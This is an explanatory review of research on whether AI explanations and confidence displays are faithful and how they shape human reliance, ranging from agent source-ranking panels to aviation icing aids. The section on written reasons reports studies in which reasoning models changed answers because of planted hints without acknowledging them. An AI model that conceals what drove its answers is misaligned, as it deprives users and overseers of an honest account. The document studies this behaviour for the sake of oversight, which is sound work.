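An AI agent may consult several sources, such as a price feed, a news search and a company database, before making a recommendation. Anbalagan, Nie and colleagues at Amazon Web Services designed a panel that displays a ranking of these sources beside the recommendation (*Visible Reasoning*, 2026). A separate program computes the ranking from a record of the agent's run. They compare this program to an auditor who examines receipts without asking the company whether its transactions were legitimate.

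Each source gets a score between 0 and 1:

score = 0.40 × FA + 0.30 × AVG + 0.20 × PERSIST + 0.10 × DEPTH

- FA is the similarity between the source's text and the final answer.
- AVG is the average similarity between the source and the agent's reasoning steps above it in the record.
- PERSIST is the share of those steps whose similarity to the source is more than 0.30.
- DEPTH is 1 ÷ (1 + n), where n is the number of those steps.

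The program measures similarity by turning each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and comparing the lists. Scores of 0.70 or more get the label "High", and scores from 0.40 up to 0.70 get "Medium".

If there are no reasoning steps above a source, AVG and PERSIST have nothing to measure. The program then gives their weight to the other two parts, so FA counts for 0.80 and DEPTH for 0.20. DEPTH is always 1 here, so the source gets 0.20 from DEPTH whatever it contains.

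This happens in the designers' main example, which concerns career advice for a fictional mathematics graduate. The graduate's social media activity suggests an interest in public policy, while the academic record and projects point to a quantitative career. The agent recommends becoming a policy analyst, and the panel puts the social media profile at the top with a score of 0.74:

0.8 × 0.68 + 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.544 + 0.20 = 0.744

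More than a quarter of the score comes from the source's position in the record. The position can even change the label. Suppose the same profile had four reasoning steps above it, each as similar to it as the final answer is. Its score would be

0.4 × 0.68 + 0.3 × 0.68 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.696

and the panel would show "Medium", although the profile and the answer were the same as before.

The rest of the score measures resemblance, not influence. A one-line search result showing that a profession is closed to new applicants could rule out a career but barely resemble the final recommendation. A long profile on the right subject could resemble the recommendation without having changed it. Anbalagan and colleagues warn that the scores are "not causal attribution", but they still call them influence scores and describe the social media profile as the primary driver of the advice.

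They tested this by removing the top-ranked source, running the agent again and measuring how similar the new answer was to the original. They then did the same with the bottom-ranked source.

| Scenario | Similarity to original answer, top source removed | Similarity to original answer, bottom source removed |
|---|---|---|
| Career advice | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Investment advice | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| Travel planning | 0.75 | 0.89 |

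Removing the top source changed the answer more in all three scenarios. In the career example, the recommendation changed from policy analyst to data scientist, which is good evidence that the profile mattered in that case. But a random ranking would get all three comparisons right one time in eight. The tools returned invented data, and the test did not cover the order of the sources in the middle. Measuring the change by similarity also favours the panel, because a source whose wording fills the answer will score highly, and removing it will change the wording even if the advice stays the same.

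A user can't tell from the scores how much more one source mattered than another. In the investment example, the agent considered whether to buy shares in the chip maker Nvidia, and its four sources scored 0.70, 0.68, 0.67 and 0.66. Anbalagan and colleagues conclude that company finances and the wider economy drove the advice more than the news did. But the company's finances, which scored highest, were only 0.04 above the news, which scored lowest, and the different labels ("High" and "Medium") make the gap look larger. In the removal test, taking out the finances reduced similarity by 0.22, about three times the 0.07 reduction from taking out the news. The ratio between the reductions was almost the same in the career example, although the scores there were far apart, at 0.74 and 0.37.

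Fifty people tried the panel in guided sessions. When asked "Did the influence-ranked evidence help you understand and trust the system's recommendation?", 46 gave a thumbs up. Someone who trusted the recommendation more without understanding it better could reasonably have answered yes. The study had no comparison group without the panel and did not measure appropriate reliance.

The most useful part of the design is probably a button for excluding a source and rerunning the agent. It gives ordinary users an intervention test, which most displays don't offer, and it would work just as well without the scores. Like other tests that change one thing at a time, it can miss the influence of sources that agree. Answers can also vary between runs, so a user should first rerun the agent with every source in place.

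### What written reasons leave out

Unlike a list of sources, a written rationale can describe how the system weighed its evidence. To test whether a rationale is accurate, researchers often introduce a known influence on the answer. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. They select the cases in which the model switches to that answer, because a faithful explanation of the switch should mention the hint.

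*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces this approach to Turpin and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that cues such as an expert's supposed opinion could change models' answers without appearing in their step-by-step explanations. Chen and colleagues applied it to reasoning models' chains of thought in 2025. When cues changed the models' answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cues only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

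Young's own study covers 12 reasoning models with openly available weights and 498 questions. A language model judged whether the reasoning relied openly on the hint. Rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had little to do with the size of the model. The type of hint mattered a lot:

| Hint | Answers it changed | Share in which the reasoning acknowledged it |
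|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question lists this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The lowest figure may be too low, because a model sometimes changes its answer by chance and then has no influence to report. Young also tried moving the wrong answer to the top of the list, which produced only 186 switches to it. If about as many switches happened by chance with the first hint, they would make up more than a quarter of that hint's 650 cases.

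The rates also depend heavily on who or what judges the reasoning. The judge found that 53.9% of responses acknowledged the professor's opinion, compared with 97.3% under a second method that first searched the reasoning for key phrases. The phrase search counts any mention of the professor, while the judge had to decide whether the answer depended on the professor's view. Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost twice the earlier 39%, perhaps because the new hints were more explicit. These percentages are therefore more useful for comparing models within a study than as fixed measures of a model.

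For users, the gap between the reasoning and the final answer matters more. In a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in the reasoning in about 87.5% of cases and in the answer in about 28.6%. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young thinks that the models suppress what they know. A simpler explanation may be that the prompt asked them only to select an answer, and a model that replies with little more than a letter gives no reasons, which is different from hiding them. Either way, someone who sees only the answer learns much less about what caused it than someone who sees the reasoning.

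Many users can't see a model's full reasoning. According to *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026), Anthropic's and OpenAI's developer interfaces return a summary written by a separate summarizer. For Claude models, the summary is about a fifth as long as the reasoning. It can therefore leave out a hint that the reasoning mentioned. This is a second way a display can be unfaithful, and studies of the full reasoning don't measure it.

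### Rationales that help predict behaviour

Hint tests can only catch omissions. They don't show whether explanations contain useful information when there is no planted hint. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* by checking whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case, a property called simulatability.

They took cases from seven datasets, on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. In one case, a model judges whether a patient has heart disease and explains its answer. An observer, which is another language model, then sees a second patient whose record differs in one or two details and predicts the first model's judgment, once without the explanation and once with it. The measure, normalized simulatability gain (NSG), is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation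 delivers:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

For GPT-5.2, the observers were right 72.50% of the time without explanations and 82.05% with them:

NSG = (0.8205 − 0.7250) ÷ (1 − 0.7250) = 0.0955 ÷ 0.2750 = 0.347

On net, the explanations therefore eliminated about a third of the observers' errors. All 18 models had a positive gain, from 11.0% for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. The gain varied more by subject, averaging 42.8% for diabetes and 6.0% for moral dilemmas. On the dilemmas, some small models' explanations made the observers' predictions worse.

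Some individual explanations were badly misleading. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving on and killing four men, or swerving and killing four women. It drove on and explained that when the numbers are equal it follows the principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, so that driving on would kill the women, it swerved. Depending on the model, between about 6% and 15% of explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction, and the rate for GPT-5.2 was 7.7%.

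Mayne and colleagues tested whether any sensible explanation would help an observer as much as the model's own. They replaced each explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The gain for the GPT-5 family fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. The models' own explanations were better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, which suggests that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. But explanations from a model with no access to the process it was explaining still provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit.

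Good predictions are therefore weaker evidence of faithfulness than the paper's title suggests. Even the earlier loan panel, which wrongly named income, would help an observer predict many decisions, because income and postcode are correlated among real applicants. Mayne and colleagues chose their second cases from real records, so the cases are realistic but still contain such correlations.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found that explanations from older models, including GPT-4, helped both people and language models predict answers to follow-up questions. Accuracy rose by an average of about 30 percentage points for a weaker language model and 15 for a stronger one, which was already more accurate without explanations. Rationales that the models wrote after answering helped slightly more than step-by-step reasoning. Mayne and colleagues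 found the same with Qwen 3 models, whose short explanations to users helped prediction more than their much longer chains of thought. These results suggest that a good summary of how a model tends to decide can be more useful to an observer than a record of one decision.

The results are less encouraging for behaviour that nobody expected. In *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), an AI investigator searched ordinary conversations for surprising responses and edited the prompts to find the causes. In one conversation, Gemma 3 27B explained a short program and, in 26 of 30 attempts, said that `randomNum(10, 2)` returns values from 2 to 9, when the correct range is 2 to 11. It made the mistake only once in 30 attempts after the investigator renamed the function's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", so the model had relied on the names instead of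 following the arithmetic.

A rationale that attributed the error to the names would have been easy to test, because it implies that editing the names should remove the error. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to write explanations of this kind. The explanations helped weak observers predict the effects of edits but misled strong ones, because they often named edits that did not have the stated effect. Training models to answer yes or no when asked whether an edit would change their behaviour worked better. The trained models did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that had only read the same conversation.

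Karvonen and colleagues found no sign that the trained models had special information about themselves, because a different model trained on the same data predicted their behaviour just as well. This conflicts with the small advantage in self-prediction that Mayne and colleagues found, although the comparison involved only two small models and tested yes-or-no predictions rather than written explanations. In both studies, an outside model could supply most or all of the predictive information that a model gave about itself.

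## How displayed confidence and reasons change what people do

In most of the prediction tests described above, the observers were language models. Researchers usually test whether a display helps people by giving volunteers a task, letting them answer, showing them an AI system's advice with or without the display, and recording their final answer. Most volunteers are online workers or students, who lack the training of a pilot or a clinician and have much less at stake.

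### Confidence figures change reliance more easily than accuracy

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) reports an early experiment in which 72 online workers guessed from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants based their guess on eight facts about the person, such as age, occupation and marital status, then chose between that guess and a real model's prediction. Half of them also saw how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people, and these figures were well calibrated.

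The confidence figures changed reliance in the right direction. Participants who saw them switched to the model's prediction more often when its confidence was above 80%, and seemed to switch slightly less often when it was below 60%. Those who didn't see them switched about equally often at every confidence level.

But final accuracy did not improve significantly. Participants working alone were right 65% of the time and the model 75%, and the model was more accurate even on cases where its confidence was low. Doubting the model on those cases didn't help because the participants, like a user of display B with no other evidence, had no better answer of their own. The study also had nine people in each of eight combinations of conditions, so it could have missed a small improvement.

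*How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance* (Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, 2023) found that showing a model's confidence can make people more or less accurate, depending on the model. In the study, 135 people identified objects in noisy photographs with help from one of three image classifiers. Some participants saw only the classifier's top answer, while others saw all 16 possible answers, shaded darker green the more confident the classifier was in each. The confidence display raised the odds of a correct final answer by 14% with the most accurate classifier, lowered them by 23% with the least accurate, and had no clear effect with the middle one.

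The least accurate classifier was also the worst calibrated, so the experiment can't separate the effect of bad advice from the effect of bad confidence figures. The shading also showed the runner-up answers, which may account for some of the difference.

### Do people notice when confidence is too high or too low?

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, varied confidence while keeping accuracy the same. In their first experiment, 126 people identified the city in a photograph from three options. The AI system was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

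| Average confidence shown | Advice adopted | Gain in accuracy from the advice | Participants who noticed the mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 6.5 points | 29% |
| 70% (matches accuracy) | 57% | 11.9 points | – |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 7.2 points | 26% |

A mismatch of ten points in either direction removed about 40% of the benefit of the advice. Most people in the two mismatched groups thought the confidence figures were about right. They had no feedback on which answers were correct, and even with feedback they would have needed many cases to notice the mismatch. Someone who sees 20 answers marked 80% expects 16 to be right. A system that is right 70% of the time gets 14 right on average, but chance alone often changes that number by two.

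In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants whether the system was overconfident or underconfident, and gave them feedback after every practice case and a summary at the end. About three-quarters of the participants in the mismatched groups now recognised the problem, and those with the overconfident system accepted less of its wrong advice. But they also rejected more of its correct advice, and their final accuracy did not improve significantly.

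The participants also trusted the system's predictions less, although it was still right 70% of the time. They seem to have concluded that it was bad at the task, whereas someone who knows that a system overstates its confidence by ten points should subtract ten points. The experiment combined the warning with the feedback, so either could have caused the distrust.

Li and Steyvers (2026) found in *Learning to Trust* that people can learn to correct a misleading confidence figure with enough practice. In each of 50 rounds, 200 participants watched a one-second animation of coloured dots. They then saw which colour the AI system judged more numerous, along with its confidence figure, and decided whether it was right. Each colour had the same number of dots, so the confidence figure was the only useful clue. After every round, participants learned whether they had judged correctly.

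| Confidence shown | Correct judgments, first ten rounds | Correct judgments, last ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a simple model, in which c is the displayed confidence and v is how likely the person thinks the system is to be right:

log(v ÷ (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c ÷ (1 − c))

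The number b represents a person's general trust in the system, and w represents how much attention they pay to the displayed confidence figure. After each round, both change in proportion to the person's surprise. Participants began with averages of about 0.60 for b and 0.69 for w, so they read "80%" as 83%. If the system was then wrong and the person had a learning rate of, say, 0.18 for both numbers, b would fall to 0.45 and w to 0.48, and the person would read the next "80%" as 75%.

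In the reversed condition, 44% of participants failed to learn the pattern, compared with less than 15% in each of the other conditions. Those who learned it ended with a w of about −2.15, so they had come to treat high confidence as a bad sign. Those who failed ended with a w of about 0.01, so they had stopped paying attention to the confidence figure. Ignoring a figure that is repeatedly misleading is sensible, but it meant they didn't use the information it contained.

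People would probably learn more slowly with real products. The confidence figures in this experiment separated right from wrong answers almost perfectly (AUROC of about 0.99), far better than language models' confidence figures usually do on factual questions. Users of real products also rarely find out within seconds whether the advice was right.

### High confidence when wrong, low confidence when right

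In Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues' *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026), 184 people attempted 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants answered, saw a suggestion labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their answer. The researchers had scripted both the suggestions and the labels, and half the suggestions were right.

On eight puzzles, correct suggestions had a high-confidence label and wrong ones had a low-confidence label. Participants' accuracy on these puzzles rose by 20 percentage points after they saw the advice. On seven puzzles the labels were reversed, and accuracy rose by only 2 points. Wrong suggestions with a high-confidence label led more people to give up a correct answer. When a correct suggestion had a low-confidence label, people who had started with a wrong answer kept it more often than they corrected it.

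Fregosi and colleagues call the first group of puzzles calibrated and the second miscalibrated. But calibration is a property of a set of answers, and a well-calibrated system will sometimes be right when its confidence is low. By their definition, 26 of display B's 100 answers would be miscalibrated (the 23 right answers marked 57.5% and the three wrong ones marked 95%), although its ECE is 0. Their experiment is closer to a test of discrimination. In the eight well-matched puzzles, confidence separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, so the 20-point gain is what people might get from an ideal display, and real displays will provide less.

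The puzzles in the two groups also differed, and everyone solved them in the same order. Some of the gap may therefore come from the puzzles.

### Reading confidence from a chatbot's wording

Chatbot users often see no confidence figure and have to judge an answer by how it sounds. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared such judgments with the models' token probabilities in experiments with 301 people. Participants read a question with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

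Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations overestimated how likely the answers were to be right. The models' token probabilities also separated right answers from wrong ones better than participants did, so they contained some information about likely errors that the explanations didn't convey. Part of the overestimate may come from the choice of questions. The researchers chose questions that covered a wide range of model confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. Someone used to a chatbot that is usually right would overestimate its accuracy on such a set. The models tested, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, are also far behind current ones.

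Steyvers and colleagues then varied the length of the explanations and how certain they sounded. Longer explanations made readers more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), which discusses this result, adds that the extra length didn't help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. When the wording matched the model's token probabilities, with hesitant language for improbable answers, readers estimated more accurately how likely an answer was to be right, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Developers who have access to those probabilities can make this improvement with little effort.

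Wording affects readers just as much when it is unrelated to the answer's quality. In Sun, Wei and colleagues' *Seeing the Reasoning* (2026), 68 people each read six short factual answers with step-by-step rationales. They accepted 96% of the answers whose rationale ended with a confident sentence, such as "I feel very certain about how I think about this question", 91% of those whose rationale expressed neither confidence nor doubt at the end, and 84% of those whose rationale ended with an expression of doubt.

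Half the rationales contained a deliberate error, which reduced acceptance of the answers only from 94% to 86%. People who accepted an answer despite a faulty rationale may not have been careless. In Sun and colleagues' example, the faulty rationale puts Miami in California but correctly concludes that it isn't on the West Coast. A reader who knows where Miami is can accept that answer and still think less of the rationale. Trust in the system is a more relevant measure, and the errors lowered it only slightly, from an average of 3.87 out of 5 after a correct rationale to 3.64 after a faulty one.

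### Reasons that persuade without informing

An explanation can increase trust even if it contains no information. Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, took this idea from an experiment in which a researcher asked to go first at a library photocopier. When the request was small, 60% of people agreed if the researcher gave no reason, 94% if the reason was being in a rush, and 93% if the reason was only "because I have to make copies".

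Eiband and colleagues built a mock-up of an app that recommends meals and divided 30 people into three groups. One group saw no explanations, one saw real explanations, and one saw empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm".

| | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
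| Chose the recommended salad for someone who dislikes salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The groups are too small for firm conclusions, and all the participants had a background in information technology. But the result suggests a useful control for other studies. If an experiment only compares giving an explanation with giving none, any increase in trust could come from the mere presence of a reason.

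*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested whether higher trust applies only to good advice, in which case it would be harmless. The three tasks were judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from a law school entrance test. The study used AI systems about as accurate as the participants, because with a much better system people can do well by accepting everything. About 100 people took part in each version of each task.

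People made more accurate decisions when they saw the AI system's advice with a confidence figure. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the system alone 84%, but people who saw its advice and confidence were right 89% of the time. Those who also saw highlighted words as an explanation were right 88% of the time, and explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on the other tasks either.

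This average combines two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the system's answer made people more accurate when the system was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the system was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that this was because most people could spot the system's mistakes in the book reviews without help, and so learned to rely on it less.

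They also tried a display that highlighted evidence for the second most likely answer whenever the system's confidence was low. People then agreed with the system less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve. Like the participants who guessed incomes, they had a reason to doubt the advice but not always a better answer.

In *The effects of explanations on automation bias*, Vered, Livni and colleagues (2023) also found, in a game and a simulated radiology task, that explanations made people faster but did not reduce over-reliance and sometimes increased it. A likely reason is that people read a persuasive explanation instead of checking the recommendation, according to a paper described in iStart's trade-press article *AI explanations may do more harm than good*.

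### Explanations that make errors cheap to check

Explanations can reduce over-reliance if they make checking easier. In *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of a correct answer. They tested this in five studies with 731 people, mainly using mazes.

In the first study, an AI system suggested which of four exits led out of a maze, and it was right 80% of the time. Half the participants also saw the suggested route drawn on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall. On mazes of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares, the drawn route did not clearly change how often people accepted wrong exits. On mazes of 50 by 50 squares, it led people to accept fewer wrong exits and improved their accuracy.

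This fits the theory. Solving a small maze takes about as little effort as checking the drawn route, but on a large maze, following the line to see whether it crosses a wall is much less work than solving the maze. In a second study, Vasconcelos and colleagues gave the route in words ("left, up, right, up") beside the maze. Participants had to trace it square by square, and over-reliance was no lower than with no explanation. In a later study, payment also affected over-reliance, which the theory predicts because a reward makes checking more worthwhile.

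The drawn route is useful because people can use it to prove the answer wrong, regardless of how the system reached it. A route that avoids every wall leads to the right exit even if the system guessed the exit and found the route afterwards, so the display doesn't need to be faithful here. Cited sources can work the same way, but a list of factors can't. A loan officer who learns that income contributed most to a refusal still doesn't know whether the applicant would have repaid.

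This difference may explain an apparently opposite finding in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (2024), where explanations based on features reduced over-reliance when decisions were easy. A list of features doesn't contain a proof, so people can probably use it to spot an error only if they already have a good idea of the answer. A drawn route helps most when people can't easily find the answer themselves.

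### Experienced players and several AI systems

Users with more experience might handle displays better. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced trivia players who competed in teams with the help of 16 AI agents built by different developers. On one type of question, a team gave its own answer, saw two agents' answers with confidence figures and explanations, and then gave a final answer. Accuracy rose from 42.8% before the advice to 81.7% after it. Choosing a correct agent answer whenever either agent had one would have given only 77.6%.

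The confidence figures contributed little to this. On a question about which element lies midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, one agent answered carbon with 93% confidence, and the other correctly answered nitrogen with 87%. The figures came from differently calibrated systems, so the answer with the higher figure was not necessarily more likely to be right. Teams rarely gave confidence as their reason for a choice. When they did, they were right only 52.3% of the time, though this figure is based on few decisions.

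Agreement from an agent had a stronger effect. Teams usually adopted a correct answer when an agent offered one, but if one of the agents repeated the team's wrong answer, teams failed to adopt the correct one 64.5% of the time. An agent that confirms a mistake seems to influence people much as a high confidence figure does.

Gor and colleagues also compared which features of an explanation predicted that players would follow it with which predicted a correct answer. Correct answers tended to come with explanations that showed an understanding of the question and reasoned coherently. Players' choices were easier to predict from superficial features, such as whether the explanation contained quotations. Pointing to specific evidence in the question predicted both. A language model rated the explanations for understanding and coherence, and people under time pressure may not have been able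 to judge these qualities as well. The study was also observational, so it can't show that quotations caused players to trust an explanation.

On another type of question, an agent could answer immediately, before the team saw its answer, and a wrong answer could cost points. Teams could silence an agent they distrusted, and one team did so after an agent answered a question about Christ with "Willy Wonka" at 90% confidence. Eight of the nine teams gained points by silencing agents. In 73% of cases they acted later than ideal, but the ideal assumes perfect foresight, and a team has no reason to silence an agent until it has seen the agent fail. Teams that manage agents this way rely on each agent's record, which they can observe, instead of on what it displays about itself.

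### Can people tell faithful explanations from plausible ones?

People cannot tell from a single explanation whether it is faithful. The loan panel that wrongly names income would look the same if the model had used income. People can notice some faults, such as a rationale that contradicts its own answer, and several participants in Sun and colleagues' study said such contradictions made them trust the system less. But an unfaithful explanation can also be consistent and sensible, with no visible fault for people to notice.

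People judge whether an explanation makes sense to them. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) showed people an image classifier with more or less meaningful explanations. Participants significantly underestimated the classifier's accuracy when the explanations were less meaningful, even though they could observe its performance. A developer who replaced a strange but faithful explanation with a sensible but unfaithful one might therefore gain users' trust.

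Explanations of this kind had the opposite effect in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, a study by Spillner, Ringe and colleagues. They asked people whether songs had won or lost in the Eurovision Song Contest, and gave some of them "bogus" explanations, which were plausible but had little to do with the AI system's prediction. Fewer of these people followed the system than of those who saw no explanation. Participants mostly followed their own intuition about the songs, and a reason they disagreed with may have made the prediction easier to reject. A comparison with faithful explanations would be needed to tell whether people recognised the bogus ones as unfaithful.

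In *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023) made the task easier by telling people how faithful each explanation was. They showed 22 computer science students and 22 doctors heat maps for image classifiers, each with a faithfulness score. The score was the share of slightly altered cases in which the explanation and the classifier gave the same or a similar result, and it was always close to either 0 or 1. Some maps highlighted a relevant part of the image, such as the spots on a butterfly's wing, and others highlighted an irrelevant part. Participants said whether they would recommend the classifier.

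A careful reader would use the score and the map together. If the score is high and the map highlights something irrelevant, the classifier probably relies on the wrong evidence. If the score is low, the map is weak evidence about the classifier and shouldn't count for or against it.

Participants who knew the subject preferred classifiers whose maps highlighted the relevant part, even when the score showed that the map was unfaithful. Doctors did this with chest X-rays, and so did students who had just learned to tell male butterflies from female ones, so the effect doesn't require years of training. People without such knowledge tended to follow the score, although not all of these results were statistically significant. The score was on the screen, so the study doesn't show that they could recognise a faithful explanation without it.

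Han and colleagues invented the classifiers and the scores and drew the maps with image-editing software. Many of the experiments above used similar methods: Fregosi and colleagues scripted their suggestions, and Vasconcelos and colleagues generated the maze routes themselves. Controlling exactly what people see makes it much easier to isolate how a display affects them. But if no model made the decision, the display can't be right or wrong about what caused it, so such experiments can't show whether the displays in real products are faithful.

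For the beer and book reviews, Bansal and colleagues used a real classifier and LIME, a combination they chose because human judges had ranked its explanations highest. That ranking measures plausibility, so using a real model doesn't settle whether the explanations reflect what drives its decisions.

The postcode model could be used for a more direct test. Some participants would see the panel that names income, and others would see a faithful panel that names the postcode. All of them would then say what they thought had caused the refusals. Half of each group could also change the files and rerun the model, which would show whether doing so helps ordinary users find the error.

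## Confidence displays and graded alarms in aviation

Psychologists studied imperfect automated advice in cockpits decades before chatbots existed. Some of their experiments tested professional pilots in flight simulators, where bad advice could make the aircraft stall, but much of the research on alarms used students.

### The experiments that defined automation bias

In an early experiment that Skitka reported to NASA, 80 students did a simplified flying task. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched several gauges and a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced when a gauge or the map required a response and recommended what to do. These students knew the aid could be wrong and the gauges and map were always right. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and recommended the wrong response to another six.

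| Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid worked | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 12 on which the aid failed | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

People with the aid made omission errors, missing an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for people without it. They also made commission errors, following an average of 3.92 of the six wrong recommendations even though the gauges or the map contradicted them. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six. On average, they thought about 82% of the aid's recommendations were right, when 94% were, so overestimating its accuracy doesn't explain these errors.

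The aid still improved performance overall because it usually worked. It raised the number of correct responses per event by about 0.13 when it worked and lowered it by about 0.52 when it failed. If people had used a less reliable aid the same way, they would have performed better without it once it failed on about 20% of events.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, tested professional pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits. Making the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to check the automation against other instruments and made fewer errors. This comparison was made afterwards, without random assignment, so careful pilots may simply feel more accountable.

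When Mosier and colleagues asked the pilots to describe their decisions, some "remembered" cues they would have expected to see but that had not been there. Pilots' own accounts are therefore weak evidence of whether they checked the automation, and researchers have to plant known errors and watch what people do instead.

### An icing aid that is right 70% of the time

Ice on an aircraft can make the wing or the tail stall, meaning it suddenly loses lift. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) describes a research programme to warn pilots about icing. In a survey of 386 pilots at regional airlines, 93% said they detected ice mainly by looking for it, but pilots can't see the tail from the cockpit. The researchers wanted to use a neural network to infer the effect of ice from how the aircraft was flying.

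A good warning has to distinguish wing ice from tail ice because the stalls they can cause require roughly opposite responses. A pilot usually recovers from a wing stall by pushing the controls forward and from a tail stall by pulling them back.

In an early test, Sarter and Schroeder had 27 pilots fly 20 simulated approaches each. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a command display that recommended a response. The aid was right 70% of the time. Bragg and colleagues report a stall rate of 30% without the aid, 18% when the aid was right, and 89% when it was wrong.

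If those rates held for every approach, an aid that was right 70% of the time would have made stalls more common overall:

0.70 × 18% + 0.30 × 89% = 39%

The aid would have had to be right about 83% of the time for pilots to do as well with it as without it. Wrong advice was particularly harmful with the command display. Bragg and colleagues still see a use for commands in emergencies that leave no time for diagnosis, but they think a status display is safer when a wrong action would be very dangerous or the pilot has time to think.

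### What confidence information added

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested whether pilots would do better if they knew when the icing aid was likely to be wrong. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Fifteen knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other 15 saw a continually updated display of its confidence. According to Price (2012), in *Preventing Misuse and Disuse of Automated Systems*, the overall reliability figure was 70%, and the updated display showed the aid's confidence for the current case and the previous four.

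Pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer icing-related stalls. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it didn't work, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. Price adds that the group with the fixed figure made twice as many errors on the main task and was more likely to follow bad advice, especially when workload was high.

Extra information can distract a busy pilot, so McGuirl and Sarter also had the pilots watch a panel for an equipment failure, which happened once per session. Every pilot in both groups missed it. McGuirl and Sarter took this as a sign that the confidence display added no burden, but Price objects that a task everyone fails can't show a difference between the groups. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much attention the display took.

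The confidence information probably came from the experimenters rather than from a working system, although the evidence is indirect. In computer simulations of level flight, the programme's neural network gave estimates of ice severity that were off by more than 1% of the difference between a clean and a typically iced aircraft in only 0.31% of the moments tested. An aid that was wrong 30% of the time is unlikely to have been that network. Sarter and Schroeder had also deliberately varied the aid's accuracy in the earlier test, which used the same 70% figure.

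Some evidence suggests that a neural network did calculate the confidence values. McGuirl and Sarter call the aid "neural net-based", and Price quotes their definition of system confidence as a "system-generated prediction of its own accuracy". Deters, Dimock and Selig (2006) describe a simulator from the same programme that included a neural network for assessing ice. But a definition of what the display represents doesn't show that a network calculated the values during the experiment.

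If the experimenters did set the confidence values, the study shows that trained pilots can use good confidence information, but not whether an icing system can produce it. A real network might assign high confidence to a wrong answer about a kind of ice that was missing from its training data, and pilots who saw that confidence might take longer to reverse a bad response. Like other experiments with scripted advice, the study also would not test whether a confidence display reflects what drives a system's decisions.

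Confidence displays helped these pilots more than they helped the people who guessed incomes in the experiment described earlier, probably because the pilots had other evidence. They could see and feel how the aircraft responded, so doubt about the advice gave them a reason to try something else.

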